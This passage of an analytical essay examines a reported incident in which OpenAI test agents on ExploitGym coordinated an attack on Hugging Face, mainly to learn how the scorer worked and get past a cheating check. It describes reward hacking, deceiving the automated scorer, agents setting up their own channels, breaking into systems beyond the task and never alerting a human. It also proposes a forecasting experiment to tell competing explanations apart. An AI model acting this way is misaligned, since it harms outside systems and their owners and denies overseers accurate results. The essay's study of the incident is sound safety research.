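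OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions, and the attack as an attempt to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. They had Sol label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason for each:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
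|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol picked one main reason for each agent, labeling about 60% as wanting to learn about the scorer and about 30% as wanting solutions or records. The researchers did not check these labels carefully, and they note that an agent might want records of past attempts to learn about the scorer. So the percentages alone don't settle the disagreement with OpenAI.

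The order of events supports Wijk and colleagues more strongly. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents found an unintended way to work out the correct flag for any of their tasks, so they did not need to steal the answers. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They spent the following days looking for ways to get past this check, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

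OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. They kept working because they were wrong about the scorer. As the reward-seeking account predicts, they acted on what they thought would be rewarded rather than what actually would have been. They would have had no reason to continue if they had only wanted the correct flag, or to fake a solution if they had wanted an honest one.

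The agents may instead have wanted to pass the task as the prompt described it, without caring about reward in general. This explanation fits almost as well, because the instructions stated the rule against other routes. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what the same agents would have done if the prompt had forbidden other routes but they had believed that only the flag counted. The incident also does not refute Turner's prediction about reward-seeking. That prediction concerns models that choose reward over completing the task, and these agents did not have that choice because the task was impossible.

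Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays an October report in *Fortune*, gives a third explanation. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors noted that an agent got the same failing mark on the test whether it admitted defeat or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the behaviour.

A short calculation shows how strong that incentive is. Suppose a pass is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and a cheat succeeds with probability $q$. On an impossible task, honesty earns 0 and cheating earns $q$ on average, so cheating is better however unlikely it is to work. If being caught cost an extra penalty $c$, cheating would earn

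$$q - (1-q)\,c$$

which is negative only if $c > q/(1-q)$. For a cheat that works 5% of the time, a penalty of about 0.053 would be enough. But this was an evaluation, so its scores did not train the agents. The missing penalty could have influenced them only if they took it into account, or if their earlier training had been scored in the same way.

### Sacrifice and restraint

Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts but would help other agents learn about the scorer. A model that seeks reward only on the current episode should refuse to do this, unless it has no reward left to lose. Many of the volunteers thought they had none left, because they had already seen the flag and expected to be disqualified. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still hoped to pass, removed its experiment shortly before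 submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

That calculation doesn't explain why agents shared useful discoveries when doing so didn't benefit them, or why Wijk and colleagues saw no agent leave the shared work to others. The agents may have cared about reward for every copy of the model, or they may have cast themselves as members of a team, as a character in a story might. OpenAI suggests a simpler explanation. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and in rare cases training had also reinforced agents for setting up their own channels. On this explanation, the agents learned a habit of cooperating and carried it into a setting where nobody wanted it.

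Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One refused to join the attack because it considered the activity malicious, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. It complied when one of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, although the group was already using a computer they had broken into. This restraint could come from the Assistant's character or from narrow rules learned in safety training. It fits narrow rules somewhat better, since a principled character who objected to the email should also have objected to the break-in.

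More often, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. A prediction based on what an honest Assistant would do would have been badly wrong.

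The incident offers little support for scheming. The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. OpenAI also found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers, and notes that the models wrote openly about their deceptions. The agent that had assigned much of the earlier work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after the search found no connection to the programs in the test. A model that wanted power for a distant goal would have had good reason to keep its access. This evidence is weak, because that agent's record ends soon afterwards and Sol did most of the searching for deception.

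### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI traced some of the behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a specified time, but its tools couldn't set the time, so it took control of parts of the system that it was not meant to touch. Both agents earned a reward. A review of written reasoning showed that such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says it can't ensure that every task has a legitimate solution.

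This history fits all the accounts to some degree. It could have taught the model to look for loopholes, to value passing over obeying, or to see itself as someone who gets around rules. According to Financiarul, Anthropic has reported a related test. After a model had repeatedly earned rewards by exploiting known loopholes, it was more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cybersecurity exercise it attacked systems outside its task to get the right answers. Rewarded shortcuts can plausibly cause this kind of behaviour, but we can't tell from the test which motive they create.

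After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. The prompt may have brought out the Assistant, made the task look less like an exam, or changed what the model expected a grader to reward. The different software may also have given the model fewer opportunities to compromise infrastructure.

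If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. Participation was nearly universal only among agents that had already found each other, usually because their tasks were impossible. A forecaster who predicted that a typical agent would not attack anyone would have been right but would have missed the most important event.

### What a fair test would need

We can explain all three bodies of evidence in several ways after the fact. To find out which account predicts best, researchers would have to collect forecasts before they see any results. Greenblatt has published some forecasts, giving about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they will virtually disappear, on tasks as hard for the new models as his are for the current ones. But these are forecasts of progress, and supporters of any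 of the four accounts could accept them. A fair test needs questions for which the accounts imply different probabilities.

Suppose an agent can't finish a task and has to report to a client. One copy believes that its grader rewards finished work, and another believes that it rewards honesty. A supporter of the reward-seeking account forecasts false reports in 60% of the first copy's runs and 10% of the second's. A supporter of the habits account forecasts 40% for both. If $k$ of $n$ reports turn out to be false and the forecast was $p$, the forecast's score is

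$$k\log p + (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

Suppose each copy makes 100 runs, and the first gives 50 false reports and the second 15. The forecasts for the first copy score equally, because 60% and 40% are equally far from the result. For the second, the reward-seeking forecast is ahead by

$$15\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} + 85\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} \approx 13.7$$

which corresponds to odds of nearly a million to one in its favour. The habits forecast loses although neither forecast was exact.

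Along with their forecasts, supporters of the persona account would have to name the character, and supporters of the habits account would have to name the habit and its trigger. It would also help to include a forecaster who uses no theory and assumes the model will do what it did on the most similar training task. An account adds nothing to prediction if its forecasts are no more accurate than this forecaster's.

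The comparison requires models that differ only in their outcome training, which the July incident can't provide. The internal model accounted for 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to Sol. But without knowing how many copies of each model OpenAI launched, we can't tell which model's copies were more likely to take part. Researchers would do better to give copies of one base model the same training on good answers, then divide them into four groups. The first group would get no outcome training, the second would be trained with reliable graders, the third with graders that sometimes reward cheating, and the fourth with those same graders and prompts that permit cheating.

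Each group would need several separately trained copies, because chance early in training can decide which strategy a model learns. Even if 100 runs of a single copy gave a result with a one-in-a-million probability of arising by chance, it would show how that copy behaves, not what its kind of training usually produces. To detect a difference between false-report rates of 10% and 20% with 80% power, researchers would need about 200 independent runs per group, and more if runs of the same copy tend to give similar results.

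The test tasks should be far from coding and contain no visible score. The agent might catalogue a museum's letters, settle a dispute between neighbours or plan a family's move abroad. Researchers would first check that the models can do such work, so that they don't mistake a lack of ability for a motive. In some runs, the approved way to finish would stop working partway through, because the agents in July began to break the rules when that happened. Most runs should go normally. Otherwise the test would measure only how models behave under unusual pressure, and a forecaster could not estimate how often they misbehave in daily use.

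Only developers have the training records and saved copies that such a test requires. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, which it says could take weeks or months. METR's own investigators could not experiment on the internal model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for OpenAI's researchers, but they had access to GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone could give Sol the impossible ExploitGym tasks again in a properly sealed environment, tell half of the agents that only the flag counts, and see how many of those submit it and stop.
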